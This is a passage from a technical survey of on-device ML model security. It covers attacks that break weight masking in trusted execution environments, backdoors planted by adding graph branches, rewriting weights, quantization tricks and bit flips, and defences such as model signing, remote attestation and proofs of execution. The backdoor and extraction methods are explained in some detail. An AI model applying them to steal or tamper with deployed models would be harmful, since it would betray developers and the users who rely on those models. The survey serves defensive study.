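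### How two teams broke ArrowCloak

Liu and colleagues also built an attack, ArrowRevelio, because a faulty proof doesn't by itself make a scheme insecure. The attack exploits how ArrowCloak adds the same arrow *v*, in different amounts, to every column in a layer, which gives the table a strong common direction.

The attack first estimates this direction with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. In the three models where the researchers checked this step, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. ArrowRevelio then removes the part along *v* from both the masked and the public weights. In a column of 768 numbers, this leaves 767 dimensions that the mask does not affect, so the attacker can match the columns by direction again. Finally, it estimates *p*ᵢ and the amount of *v* in each column, subtracts the mask and rescales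 the result.

Liu and colleagues tried this on six model-task combinations and restored 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their original positions. The three copied classification models gave the same answer as the originals for 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. A copied model that outlines regions in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. The attack on BERT-Base took under 12 seconds and needed only the masked weights and the exact public model the developer had started from, with no queries or training data.

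Using more secret vectors makes the attacker's copy worse, because the attacker has to discard more of each column. The researchers tested this with a version of BERT-Base that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The copy agreed with the original 95.53% of the time with 64 vectors, 74.43% with 256, and 48.05% with 512, which is about what guessing would achieve. But the TEE's work grows with the number of vectors. With 512, it does as much arithmetic as it would by running all the protected multiplications itself.

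Zhou and colleagues published a broader attack, Collapse, the following month. They showed that the masks in seven published schemes are all special cases of

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.

*S* changes a small number of weights, *L* adds multiples of a few shared vectors, *D* scales the columns, and Π shuffles them. Even when all four are applied, enough of each column's direction remains visible.

Some schemes change their masks regularly so that an attacker can't collect much data about any one of them. Collapse exploits these changes by lining up at least four differently masked versions of the same weights and using the differences between them to separate the masks from the model. It then compares the result with the public model and finishes with a short round of training.

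The researchers tested five of the schemes, including NNSplitter, ArrowCloak and TSQP, which hides the scales of a quantized model. They also tested all four kinds of mask combined. On average, the copies were between 90.0% and 90.6% accurate, compared with 62.5% for black-box copies and 91.1% for an attacker with the unprotected model. The targets included language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, so masking is no safer for small language models than for image models. The tests covered only the masking step of each scheme, and some complete systems have other defences that might make the attack harder. Each result comes from a single run.

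Zhou and colleagues proposed their own repair, which blends columns with other columns and rows with other rows. It took about as long to run as ArrowCloak and lowered the average accuracy of the copies to the black-box level. For one small language model, however, the copy was 66.9% accurate, compared with 51.2% for the black-box copy. The researchers didn't adapt Collapse to the new masks, and they don't claim that the repair is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also withstood the attack it was designed to stop, so these results don't show that the repair would withstand an adapted attack.

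All these masks are meant to keep the weights secret. Liu et al. and Zhou et al. both assume an attacker who watches the accelerator but lets it compute correctly. A device owner who wants to deceive an insurer could make the accelerator return a wrong product, and the TEE would then recover a wrong answer from it. Some designs guard against this. Slalom, one of the first to split the work between a TEE and a graphics chip, checks the chip's results, and TSQP includes an integrity monitor.

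### Newer systems

Several newer systems again run the whole model in protected memory, but give it access to an accelerator. TZ-LLM runs a language model in the secure world of TrustZone. It decrypts later parts of the model while computing earlier ones, expands secure memory when the model needs it, and includes a small driver that lets the NPU work on protected data. TZ-LLM takes 5% to 28% longer than an unprotected model to produce the first token. Later tokens take 1.3% to 4.9% longer, presumably because the weights are already in place. These delays are much smaller than a 50-fold slowdown, but the trusted computing base now includes the language-model software and the driver.

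FlexServe also uses TrustZone, assigning secure memory in small pages and switching the NPU between protected and ordinary work. ASGARD puts the model in a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the main operating system) and gives it direct access to the accelerator. It keeps the trusted computing base small by removing unnecessary software from the virtual machine.

TensorShield is a partitioned design that keeps the most critical arrays of weights in the TEE. It identifies them by analysing how the model's attention to parts of the input changes. The TensorShield paper reports nearly the same protection as with the whole model inside. But the design selects these arrays after training, the approach that Zhang and colleagues found so hard to get right, so an independent attack on it would be especially useful.

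Amulet masks the entire model once, in advance, and needs only two exchanges with the TEE per answer: one to mask the input and one to restore the output. For a single layer, the principle is that the TEE turns the input *X* into *PXQ* and the weights *W* into *Q*⁻¹*WR*, where *P*, *Q* and *R* are secret random tables. The accelerator multiplies the two, *Q* cancels out, and the result is *PXWR*, which can go straight into the next layer if that layer's mask first cancels *R*. Functions such as ReLU act on each number separately, which would break this scheme, so Amulet rewrites them in a form that works on masked data. Mao and colleagues give a proof that the masked model reveals nothing about the original weights.

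MirageNet, called ConvShatter in the paper's text, masks image models. It splits each filter into two parts, a random one shared with the layer's other filters and a remainder, then mixes in decoys and shuffles everything. It also adds random numbers to the input, and the TEE removes their effect by subtracting a correction it computed in advance. As written, the two published algorithms are inconsistent. One computes the correction for a single fixed set of random numbers, while the other draws new numbers for every input but still subtracts the old correction, which would give wrong answers.

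Zheng and colleagues report that copies of models protected by MirageNet were only 0.56 times as accurate as black-box copies. But an attacker who finds that the masked weights make the copy worse can ignore them and use black-box access, so the result doesn't mean that MirageNet protects a model better than a TEE containing the whole model. The preprint also seems unfinished, since its abstract gives a 16% reduction in overhead followed by a note to insert the real value.

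| System | Protection and hardware | Attacker assumed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Whole language model; Arm TrustZone with NPU | Controls the operating system, or reads memory through other hardware | 5.2–28.3% more time to the first token |
| FlexServe | Whole language model; Arm TrustZone with NPU | Controls the operating system's kernel | None given by Huang and colleagues |
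| ASGARD | Whole model; protected virtual machine with on-chip accelerator | Controls software outside the virtual machine | None given by Huang and colleagues |
| TensorShield | Selected weights; TEE with ordinary processing outside | Reads everything outside the TEE | Up to 25.35 times faster than earlier TEE systems, after 23 to 85 minutes of hardware profiling |
| Amulet | Masked model; TEE with graphics chip | Controls everything outside the TEE, with unlimited queries | 2.8–4.8 times the running time of an unprotected model |
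| MirageNet | Masked image model; TEE with graphics chip | Sees everything outside the TEE, knows the method and has up to 10% of the training data | 29% fewer images per second than the TEE and graphics chip without its masking |

The overheads were measured on different devices and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. MirageNet's figure, for instance, is an average over two sets of images with a single small model. All the results in the table come from the systems' own developers, and neither ArrowRevelio nor Collapse includes tests of any of the six. Outsiders took about a year to find the flaw in ArrowCloak.

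App developers can't easily adopt these systems yet. A protected model needs matching support from the model format, the runtime, the accelerator's driver and the TEE. Huang and colleagues found no widely used software that provides all of this without extra work for the developer.

### If the hardware itself has a flaw

All these results assume that the TEE works as intended. Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues also exclude side channels, which can leak data from a TEE.

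In May 2026, The New Indian Express reported that researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, had tested seven AI accelerators from major vendors. Malicious apps could make six of them carry out privileged operations. According to the researchers, the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and potentially more than 100 million devices.

They call this a confused deputy attack. The accelerator has privileges that an ordinary app lacks and operates outside many of the operating system's checks, so an app can try to use it to do things the app isn't allowed to do. The newspaper's account doesn't mention a stolen model, but an accelerator that can be tricked into reading another app's memory could presumably read an unprotected model there too.

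Masked designs are built on the assumption that the attacker can see the accelerator's memory, so the flaw would reveal little that their designers hadn't planned for. TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD let the accelerator handle readable weights and depend on its driver and memory controls to keep other apps out, so a flaw in these could expose the whole model. It is unclear from the report whether the researchers tested any accelerator in this protected mode.

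The same report describes a flaw in several Qualcomm Snapdragon and modem chips for phones, industrial systems and cars. Kaspersky, a security company, had disclosed it a month earlier. The flaw is in the BootROM, the permanent code that begins secure boot. Attackers could use it to access stored data and sensors, and in some cases take full control of the device. The report doesn't mention model theft here either, or any chip for smart glasses.

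A flaw at this level could be worse for model protection than one in the accelerator. An attacker who takes control before secure boot has checked anything might be able to load an altered version of the TEE's software, and then neither masking nor partitioning would help. The manufacturer can't replace the flawed code with an ordinary update, because it is part of the chip.

Researchers at ETH Zurich found a related problem in AMD's EPYC processors, which AMD has since patched. The flaw let a malicious cloud provider read the encrypted memory of virtual machines and forge attestations. EPYC processors are made for servers, but a similar flaw in a phone would undermine the first step of Offline Model Guard, because an attacker could use a forged attestation to obtain the model and its key.

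## Changing a deployed model: laboratory attacks

Masking and protected memory mainly keep a model's weights secret. An attacker who wants to change the model's answers can add operations to it, overwrite its weights, tamper with it before the developer converts it for the device, or alter the code that supplies its input. Researchers have tried all four methods, mostly on copies they controlled.

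### Adding a branch to the model

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) adds a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it or changing its original weights. It unpacks the model file into a computation graph, which lists the model's operations and how they connect. It then adds a second path from the input to the output and repacks the file.

The second path contains a trigger detector, a small network that estimates the probability *p* that the attacker's chosen object is in the picture. If *p* is above 0.5, the model returns an answer that the attacker fixed in advance. Otherwise it returns its usual answer. Neural networks have no "if" statement, so the researchers built one out of arithmetic:

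*m* = sign(ReLU(*p* − 0.5))

*y* = *mt* + (1 − *m*)*f*

Here *f* is the model's usual answer and *t* is the attacker's. Suppose *f* is "cat" with a score of 0.8 and *t* is "dog" with a score of 0.99. If *p* is 0.9, ReLU passes on 0.4, the sign function turns this into 1, and the model answers "dog". If *p* is 0.1, ReLU gives 0 and the answer remains "cat". (The published pseudocode omits the 0.5, so any probability above zero would set off the backdoor.)

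The detector has to recognise a real object from any distance or angle. Li and colleagues took five photographs of each trigger, pasted resized and distorted copies into 13,394 public images, and trained the detector for about an hour. The detector keeps only the strongest response at each of several scales, wherever it occurs in the picture, so even a small object in a corner can set it off.

Thirty volunteers then made their own versions of three triggers and photographed them indoors, outdoors and in portraits.

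| Trigger | Photos with the trigger that the detector caught | All photos it classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a 93.5% trigger rate for the backdoor, but this figure covers only the alert icon and includes photos without a trigger that the detector correctly ignored. Judging by the published percentages, an attacker holding up the icon succeeds in 89.3% of photos (75 of 84). The lower rates may still be enough against a camera that films continuously, because the attacker gets many chances.

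The researchers added the icon detector to five common image models. It delayed each answer by at most 1.3 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because it sometimes reacted to ordinary pictures. Users would be unlikely to notice either effect, though the delay may be longer on a phone than on the server the researchers used.

### What happened in the 116 apps

Li and colleagues also searched 43,507 Google Play apps and found 116 with models in Google's TensorFlow or TFLite formats. A program extracted each model, added the backdoor and rebuilt the app. Afterward, 54 of the apps (46.6%) still worked. One was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, and 20 others had at least 100,000.

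An attack counted as successful if the altered app ran normally without crashing, which doesn't prove that the trigger worked in all 54 apps. The paper demonstrates the trigger working in three. A driving assistant read a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". A banknote reader for blind people identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. A face-recognition app identified anyone holding a handwritten sign as another person. The attacker needed a photograph of that person in advance.

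In 34 of the 62 failures, the app detected the repackaging, for example by checking the developer's signature while running. The other 28 apps used file formats, inputs or data types that the prototype didn't support, but a more complete tool could probably handle these. Excluding these 28 apps, the apps' own protection stopped the attack in 34 of 88 cases, or 39%.

Someone who can rebuild an app could also put the malicious behaviour in its ordinary code, where an "if" statement takes one line, but behaviour hidden in the model is harder to find. Li and colleagues submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on a file, and none of the programs flagged them. These programs mostly look for suspicious code, which DeepPayload doesn't add. The test is more than five years old, so current scanners may do better.

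### Rewriting the weights

Anyone who inspects the model's structure can see a branch in its graph. An attacker can avoid this by changing only the weights, but TFLite models don't support the gradient calculations used in training. Gradients measure how much the model's error changes with each weight. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou et al., 2024) presents REOM, which converted most of the models tested back into a form that supports gradients.

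*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei et al., 2025) describes a similar attack, BARWM. The attacker copies the layers and connections of an extracted model into a new, trainable one, transfers the weights, and trains it further until it has learned the backdoor. The trigger is a faint change to the pixels that differs for every picture and is hidden by steganography (concealing information in an image).

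People are less likely to notice this trigger than a sticker on a sign. But the attacker has to edit the digital image before it reaches the model, which is difficult when the image comes straight from the victim's camera. A pattern this faint would probably not survive being printed and photographed. DeepPayload's triggers are more conspicuous but work on physical objects.

TYPHON, published in 2026, changes weights without training. According to a survey by Huang and colleagues, it rebuilds the read-only model as a writable one, calculates new values for selected weights, and writes them in. It can make the model less accurate or add a backdoor. They report that the model remains useful on ordinary inputs, but give no success rates or accuracy figures. Yujin Huang and Xingliang Yuan worked on both the attack and the survey, so the survey's account is not an independent assessment.

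THEMIS, the watermarking tool, is roughly comparable because it also makes a model writable and solves for new weights without training. It reduced accuracy much more when it didn't have the original training data, which an attacker who has taken a model from an app usually lacks too. TYPHON may choose weights better, but Huang and colleagues still call finding the right ones an open problem. A model has many interdependent weights, and without gradients it is hard to tell which ones control a particular answer.

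The subnet replacement attack in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* requires less knowledge, because the attacker needs the model's architecture but not its weights. The attacker trains a small network to react to the trigger and writes it over part of the victim's model. An architecture recovered from radio emissions, as in the Edge TPU experiments, could therefore help an attacker tamper with a model whose weights remain secret, provided the attacker has a way to write to it.

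Weights can also hide ordinary malware. In *MalModel*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) conceal a malicious program among a model's parameters and report that the attack worked on 41% of the apps with on-device models that they tested. The model file mainly serves to hide the program, which does the damage.

### Backdoors that quantization switches on

An attacker who trains the original model can also plant a backdoor that does nothing until the developer quantizes the model for the device. Quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of a scale *s*. The rounding errors are usually small and tend to cancel, but the attacker can choose weights whose errors add up.

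Suppose the trigger switches on eleven inputs, each with a value of 1. Ten of them have a weight of 0.06 and the last has a weight of −0.6. At full precision the sum is

10 × 0.06 − 0.6 = 0,

so the trigger has no effect. With *s* = 0.1, each 0.06 is rounded to 0.1, while −0.6 stays the same. The sum becomes

10 × 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.4,

which could be enough to activate a neuron that changes the answer. No weight has moved by more than 0.04.

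Huang and colleagues describe an attack that Ma and colleagues built on this principle. The backdoor is dormant and undetectable in the full-precision model until standard conversion to 8-bit weights activates it. The attacker doesn't need access to the phone or watch, but has to supply the model that the developer converts, for example by publishing it as a free download.

A developer who tests only the full-precision version would find nothing wrong, then convert the model and sign the result without knowing it contains a backdoor. Testing the converted file is more likely to reveal the backdoor, but only if the tests include something like the trigger.

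Another supply-chain attack drains the battery. Many accelerators save energy by skipping zeros in a model's intermediate results. Wang and colleagues added training examples that make these zeros rarer, a method called sponge poisoning. Huang and colleagues report that, in Wang and colleagues' tests on mobile processors, the poisoned models used more energy and took longer to run, with no loss of accuracy. The attack affects only chips that skip zeros. A watch wearer might attribute the extra drain to an ageing battery.

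### Changing the picture before it reaches the model

In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed how an app prepares its model's input and left the model itself unchanged. They examined 517 Google Play apps, and their attack worked on 261 of the 320 that used ML Kit.

The attack adds code to a repackaged app to change how the app resizes or rotates pictures or rescales their colours. The app still runs, but its answers become less accurate or slower. The effect can be large because a model needs its input numbers in a fixed format. If the model was trained on colours in the order red, green, blue and the added code swaps the first and last, a red apple reaches the model as a blue one. If it was trained on brightness values from 0 to 1 and receives values from −1 to 1, a medium grey arrives as roughly 0, which is black on the scale used in training.

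The attacker must be able to change the app's code but doesn't need the model's weights or architecture. Encrypting the model or checking its hash would not prevent this attack. Running the model in a TEE would help only if the image were also prepared there.

### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change the weights after the app has loaded them. Most small models store each weight as an 8-bit signed number, in which the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. If the stored number is multiplied by a scale of 0.02 to get the weight, the weight changes from 0.10 to −2.46. Flipping the lowest bit instead changes it only to 0.08.

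A few well-chosen flips can therefore do more damage than many random ones. To choose them, an attacker can work on a separate copy of the model and estimate the effect of each flip. For a small change, the increase in the model's error is roughly

Δ*L* ≈ *g* × Δ*w*,

where Δ*w* is the change in the weight and *g* is the gradient of the error for that weight. The most useful flips are large changes to weights with large gradients. This normally requires the weights, so an earlier theft of the model makes the attack easier.

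The usual way to flip the bits is Rowhammer. A computer's main memory stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program rapidly accesses one row many times, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and change bits there, even if the program isn't allowed to write to them. The attacker has to run a program on the same device and get the model's weights placed beside memory that the program can access. Only some memory cells flip, so the target bit also has to be stored in one of them.

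Rakin's (2022) doctoral thesis presents an early example, the Bit-Flip Attack, which disrupts a network by flipping a few bits in the main memory that holds its weights. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* describes a newer, subtler attack that uses Rowhammer to plant a backdoor by flipping a single bit, without making the model perform worse on ordinary inputs.

The attack targets weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which include an exponent, such as the −3 in 1.5 × 2⁻³. Flipping one exponent bit can multiply the weight by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, depending on the bit. A weight enlarged this way can act as a backdoor if it links the answer the attacker wants to a neuron that rarely responds to ordinary pictures. The trigger then only has to activate that neuron.

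Many models on phones and wearables have no 32-bit weights, but their scales can have the same weakness. In a ternary model, changing one weight from −1 to +1 moves it by only two steps. But if 128 weights share a scale stored as a standard 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the scale's top exponent bit can turn it from 0.01 into about 655, which makes those weights 65,536 times as large. This effect was calculated, not tested on such a model, but it suggests that the scales need the most protection.

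Defences that guard only the weights leave other targets exposed. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models compiled into programs, which contain machine instructions as well as weights. Flipping a bit in an instruction can change the computation without changing any weights. *Deep-TROJ* (2024) describes an attack on the addresses the device uses to find each block of weights. The device then reads the wrong block, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears in the input.

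These attacks change the model in memory, so the model file in storage remains intact and a hash check at loading does not detect them. Reloading the model usually restores the correct weights. Some defences keep checking the model for flipped bits while it runs.

### Voltage dips and lasers on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers usually lack the type of memory that Rowhammer affects. They keep their program and weights in flash memory, and their working data in a small static memory that doesn't leak charge in the way Rowhammer exploits. An attacker who holds the device can use fault injection instead.

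A chip needs a minimum voltage to finish each operation on time. An attacker who briefly lowers the voltage at the right moment may make the processor skip an instruction or store a wrong number. A laser pulse creates a small current where it hits the silicon and can change a single bit, but the attacker first has to open the chip's packaging. A changed weight stays wrong until the device reloads it, whereas a skipped instruction may spoil only one answer.

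An attacker can cause a random error without the weights, but needs detailed knowledge of the model to produce a particular wrong answer. The timing of the attack also matters because a network performs thousands or millions of similar multiplications, most of which barely affect the result.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the TinyML survey by Huckelberry and colleagues lists fault injection among the hardware threats to microcontrollers. The countermeasures include voltage regulators, circuits that detect drops in supply voltage, and error-correcting memory. Unlike masking, these don't require the processor to repeat the model's arithmetic, so they suit small devices better. But the manufacturer has to build them into the device, and none stops every fault.

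### What the attacker needs

| Attack | What changes | Weights needed? | Physical access needed? | Shared memory needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload | Computation graph | Model file, but no analysis of the weights | No | No |
| TYPHON | Selected weights | Yes | No | No |
| BARWM | Weights, through further training | Yes | No | No |
| Subnet replacement | Part of the network | No, only the architecture | No, if software can write to the model | No |
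| Quantization backdoor | Model before conversion | Yes, the attacker supplies them | No | No |
| Altered preprocessing | App code | No | No | No |
| Rowhammer | Bits in main memory | Usually, to choose the bits | No | Yes, the same memory chips |
| Voltage or laser fault | A calculation or stored value | Only for a targeted change | Yes | No |

"No" under physical access means that the attacker does not need to use laboratory equipment on the victim's device, but they still have to get the altered model or app onto it.

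### From the attacker's phone to the victim's

Li et al. and Sang et al. altered apps they had downloaded themselves. Anyone can do this in private and retry after every crash. Altering one's own copy of an app is enough to defraud a remote party that trusts the phone's result, such as a bank that accepts its face check.

To harm other users, the attacker has to distribute the altered app. Android rejects updates that aren't signed with the installed app's key, so victims would have to install the altered version as a new app, perhaps from a third-party store. Huang and colleagues consider repackaging impractical and detectable once an app is on users' devices. This seems right for people who only install updates from the official store, but less so for those who download a free copy of a paid app. An attacker who controls the developer's signing key can sign an altered update that Android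 will accept.

Altering a model that is already on a victim's device is harder still. Li and colleagues describe two ways to do it without repackaging the app. If an app downloads its model over an insecure connection, an attacker on the network could substitute another. If it keeps the model in storage that other apps can write to, a malicious app could find and replace it. They did not test either method across the 116 apps, because such cases are hard to examine in large numbers. An attacker with the operating system's privileges could overwrite nearly any model in the normal world, but would often profit more from reading the user's messages and passwords.

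The 54 apps therefore show that developers had left models open to alteration, but not that an attacker could have reached the apps' users. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the developers and did not name the apps.

### Tampering outside the laboratory

All the integrity attacks in the survey by Huang and colleagues come from research papers. Neither the survey nor the DeepPayload paper describes a confirmed case of a criminal altering a model on someone's phone or wearable. The survey is about phones and the DeepPayload experiments used phone apps, so neither provides direct evidence on watches, earbuds or medical patches.

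This is only weak evidence that such tampering doesn't happen. Researchers who invent attacks aren't looking for criminals who use them, and a victim would have trouble recognising an attack. A backdoored model works normally nearly all the time, and when it gives a wrong answer, the user will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Security companies would be more likely to find a case, but the antivirus programs in the VirusTotal test missed all 54 altered apps.

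## Signatures, attestation and proofs of correct execution

Users are unlikely to notice a backdoor, but developers can use cryptography to check whether a device still has the exact file they released.

Suppose an insurer gives a discount to customers who exercise, and a model on each customer's watch classifies their movements. Before relying on the result, the insurer would want to know whether the model file is the one the developer released (checked with a signature), whether this watch has it installed (remote attestation), and whether it produced the reported result (a proof of execution). If the insurer doesn't trust the watch's chip, it needs a proof that works without that trust, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

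### Is the file the one the developer released?

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, a configuration file and, for a language model, a tokenizer. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends a single signature over a manifest that lists every file with its hash.

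The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools and standards for open-source software, released a format for such signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into the manifest and signs the manifest with the developer's secret key. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. Developers can use a company certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, a signing service, so they don't have to manage long-term keys if they choose Sigstore. The accompanying software, *Model Signing*, also works with keys stored in security hardware.

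To check the model, a device first confirms that it trusts the signer, then verifies the signature on the manifest. It then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the one listed in the manifest. The check fails if any hash doesn't match. IBM signs its Granite language models this way, though it still calls the feature experimental.

This check would expose a rewritten weight or the branch that DeepPayload adds to a model, because either one changes a hash. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, which sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, makes the same point about malicious layers that barely affect accuracy.

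The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only if every device checks for the right signer. Otherwise, an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key, and the signature will be valid.

Developers also have to sign the version they ship. Watches and phones rarely run the exact file that came out of training, and the coalition's guidance calls for a new signature after every change, including quantization. If the device itself converts or compiles the model when it first loads, the signature won't match the converted copy, so the device has to check the signature on the original and protect the copy by other means.

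### The gap between check and use

A model with 2 billion 1-bit weights takes up 250 MB. At an assumed hashing speed of 500 MB a second, a device would take half a second to do one full check. A real file would take slightly longer because it also contains the scales.

A half-second check is acceptable when glasses load a model once in the morning, but too slow to repeat for every token. The 1-bit model in the smart-glasses demonstration produced a token about every 65 milliseconds, so a full check would take nearly eight times as long as generating a token.

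Devices tend to check a model once and then trust it. This leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which an attacker can change the file after the check but before the program loads it, or change the weights in memory later. To prevent the first attack, the device can read the file once into memory that other software can't write to, then hash and run that copy.

A hash tree makes it possible to check parts of a model separately. The developer splits the file into blocks, say 256 blocks of about 1 MB, and hashes each one. They then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair:

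parent = *H*(left ‖ right),

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. This turns 256 hashes into 128, then 64, and eventually a single root hash, which the developer signs. To check one block, the device hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each of the eight levels (since 2⁸ = 256), and compares the outcome with the signed root. With 32-byte hashes, this takes only 256 bytes of extra data. At 500 MB a second, hashing the block takes about 2 milliseconds, so the device can check each block just before using it.

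*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes moving the integrity check to the graphics chip that runs the model. Normally, the main processor hashes the model file and then sends it to the graphics chip, and an attacker may be able to alter it on the way or after it arrives. In the proposed design, the graphics chip receives the model first and builds the hash tree itself, hashing many blocks at once.

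The paper's code doesn't fully close the gap, however. Its sample loader reads the file from disk once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The loader also marks the model as intact without comparing its hash with an expected value, unless the user supplies keys for a signature check. For models that don't fit in the graphics chip's memory, the proposed procedure deletes each block after hashing it, so the chip has to load the block again before using it.

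Spoczynski and Melara claim that the check takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. At the 3 TB/s memory bandwidth they cite, a chip could read a gigabyte from its memory in a third of a millisecond. But sending that gigabyte to the chip at the 32 GB/s they also cite takes about 31 milliseconds, so the claim could hold only for a model already in the chip's memory.

The system is designed for server models that can exceed 100 GB, and the paper lists small edge devices as future work. A phone's main processor and graphics chip normally share the same memory, so less copying needs protection. However, an attacker with the operating system's privileges could still write to that memory. The proposed hardware protection also depends on Intel server features that the paper treats as still to come.

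### Is it installed on this device?

A valid signature shows the insurer that a file is genuine, but the watch may be running a different file. An attacker who controls the watch's software may also have removed the signature check.

Secure boot protects the code that checks signatures. The root of trust verifies the bootloader with a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip, and the bootloader verifies the operating system. If any signature is wrong, the device stops booting or starts a recovery mode.

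On a microcontroller, developers often build the weights into the firmware, so secure boot checks the model along with the rest of the firmware. On a phone, the secure boot chain usually ends with the operating system. Android continues to check its system partition with a hash tree as it reads each block. But an app's model arrives later, with the app or as a separate download, so either the app or a TEE has to check it.

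Secure boot takes place entirely on the device, so the insurer needs remote attestation to check that it happened. RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, defines the roles involved. Here, the watch is the *attester* and the insurer is the *relying party*. A *verifier*, which the insurer may run itself, evaluates the watch's evidence. The chip maker is an *endorser* because it vouches for the watch's signing key. The developer is a *reference value provider* because they supply the expected hashes of the genuine software and model.

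A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the watch a new random number *c*, called the challenge.
2. The watch's root of trust measures the installed software and model, which means that it hashes them. It can combine several components into one value by computing *m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(componentᵢ)) for each in turn.
3. The root of trust signs *c* and the final measurement *m* with a secret key that only this watch has.
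4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that *c* is the number it just sent, and compares *m* with the developer's reference value. It then tells the insurer whether the watch passed.

Without the challenge, a customer could record an honest report, replace the model and send the old report again.

Combining everything into one measurement keeps the report short, but the developer has to list more permitted values. If customers may use any of 20 software versions with any of 5 model versions, the developer must list 100 values. Separate measurements of the software and the model would require only 25.

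Attestation covers a model only if the root of trust measures it, and the integrity services on phones don't measure models directly. Google's Play Integrity service can give an app's developer a signed verdict on whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed and whether the phone is a genuine Android device. Repackaged apps, such as the 54 altered apps in the DeepPayload study, should fail this test. The verdict therefore indirectly protects a model inside the app's package, but it contains no hash of the model. It also doesn't cover a model that the app downloads later, or weights that someone changes in memory.

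Apple's App Attest creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to the developer's app on a genuine Apple device. The app can then sign its messages with this key. The certificate identifies the app but does not identify its model. A developer could have the app include the model's hash in each signed message, but ordinary app code would compute that hash, so an attacker who controls this code could send the expected hash while running another model.

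### Did it produce this answer?

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that attestation shows what software a device has installed but not what the device computes afterward. Malicious software on the watch could leave the genuine model in place and send the insurer an invented result. Sharif's proposal to the IETF, which is a draft and not a standard, states that no production system yet signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version and its training data.

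A proof of execution is a signed statement that an exact program ran to completion and produced a given output. The root of trust supervises the program while it runs, then signs the statement. VECODI produces these proofs for neural networks on microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for small chips. It also keeps the model secret and limits how often anyone can use it.

The system has four parties. The *model provider* develops the model and decides who may use it, the *device* runs it, the *consumer* requests answers, and the *verifier* checks them. The same company can be both consumer and verifier, as the insurer might be.

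Running everything in the secure world to protect the model would put a large neural-network library next to the device's most sensitive keys, where a bug in the library could expose them. The test board also lacks the memory for this, since it has 64 KB for the secure world and the model alone takes up about 76 KB.

Kiri and colleagues created a third environment, called Shangri-La, alongside the normal and secure worlds. It occupies ordinary memory, but the secure world controls when other software can reach that memory. The program inside can use the normal world's memory and sensors but can't access the secure world. The normal world can't change the program or read its private data.

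The procedure works as follows:

1. *Installation.* The provider puts the program and the model on the device, with the private part of the model encrypted. The program contains both the code that reads the sensor and the code that runs the model. The secure world stores a hash that identifies the program and model, together with the decryption key.
2. *Authorisation.* The provider signs a token that names a consumer and sets a maximum number of runs. The secure world stores this limit and counts the runs.
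3. *Creation.* The secure world recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they match, it locks the memory that contains the program and decrypts the private weights into another locked area.
4. *Execution.* The consumer signs a request with the next counter value. The secure world checks the signature, the counter and the limit, and turns off interrupts, the signals that would let other software take over the processor. It unlocks the memory and starts the program. When the program finishes, the secure world erases its working memory and locks everything again.
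5. *Proof.* The secure world signs a statement with the device's secret key.

The statement has the form

*T* = Sign(program ‖ counter ‖ model identifier ‖ settings ‖ answer ‖ provider's public key).

If someone changes the answer after it is signed, the signature no longer matches. If they resend an old answer, the counter is wrong. If they reset the device during a run, the device produces no proof. The statement does not include the sensor data, so the verifier can check an answer about a photograph without seeing the photograph.

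The run counter also limits query-based copying, because the provider decides how many runs to allow and the owner can't reset the counter. But the token, as described, contains no date or serial number, so if a provider later lowered the limit, the owner could presumably restore the higher one by resubmitting the old token.

The researchers tested VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with a 110 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 processor, using a small image-recognition network.

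| Operation | Time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise a consumer | 457.03 ms | When the user or limit changes |
| Create the environment | 76.57 ms | Typically once per session |
| Run the model | 1,161.76 ms | For every answer |
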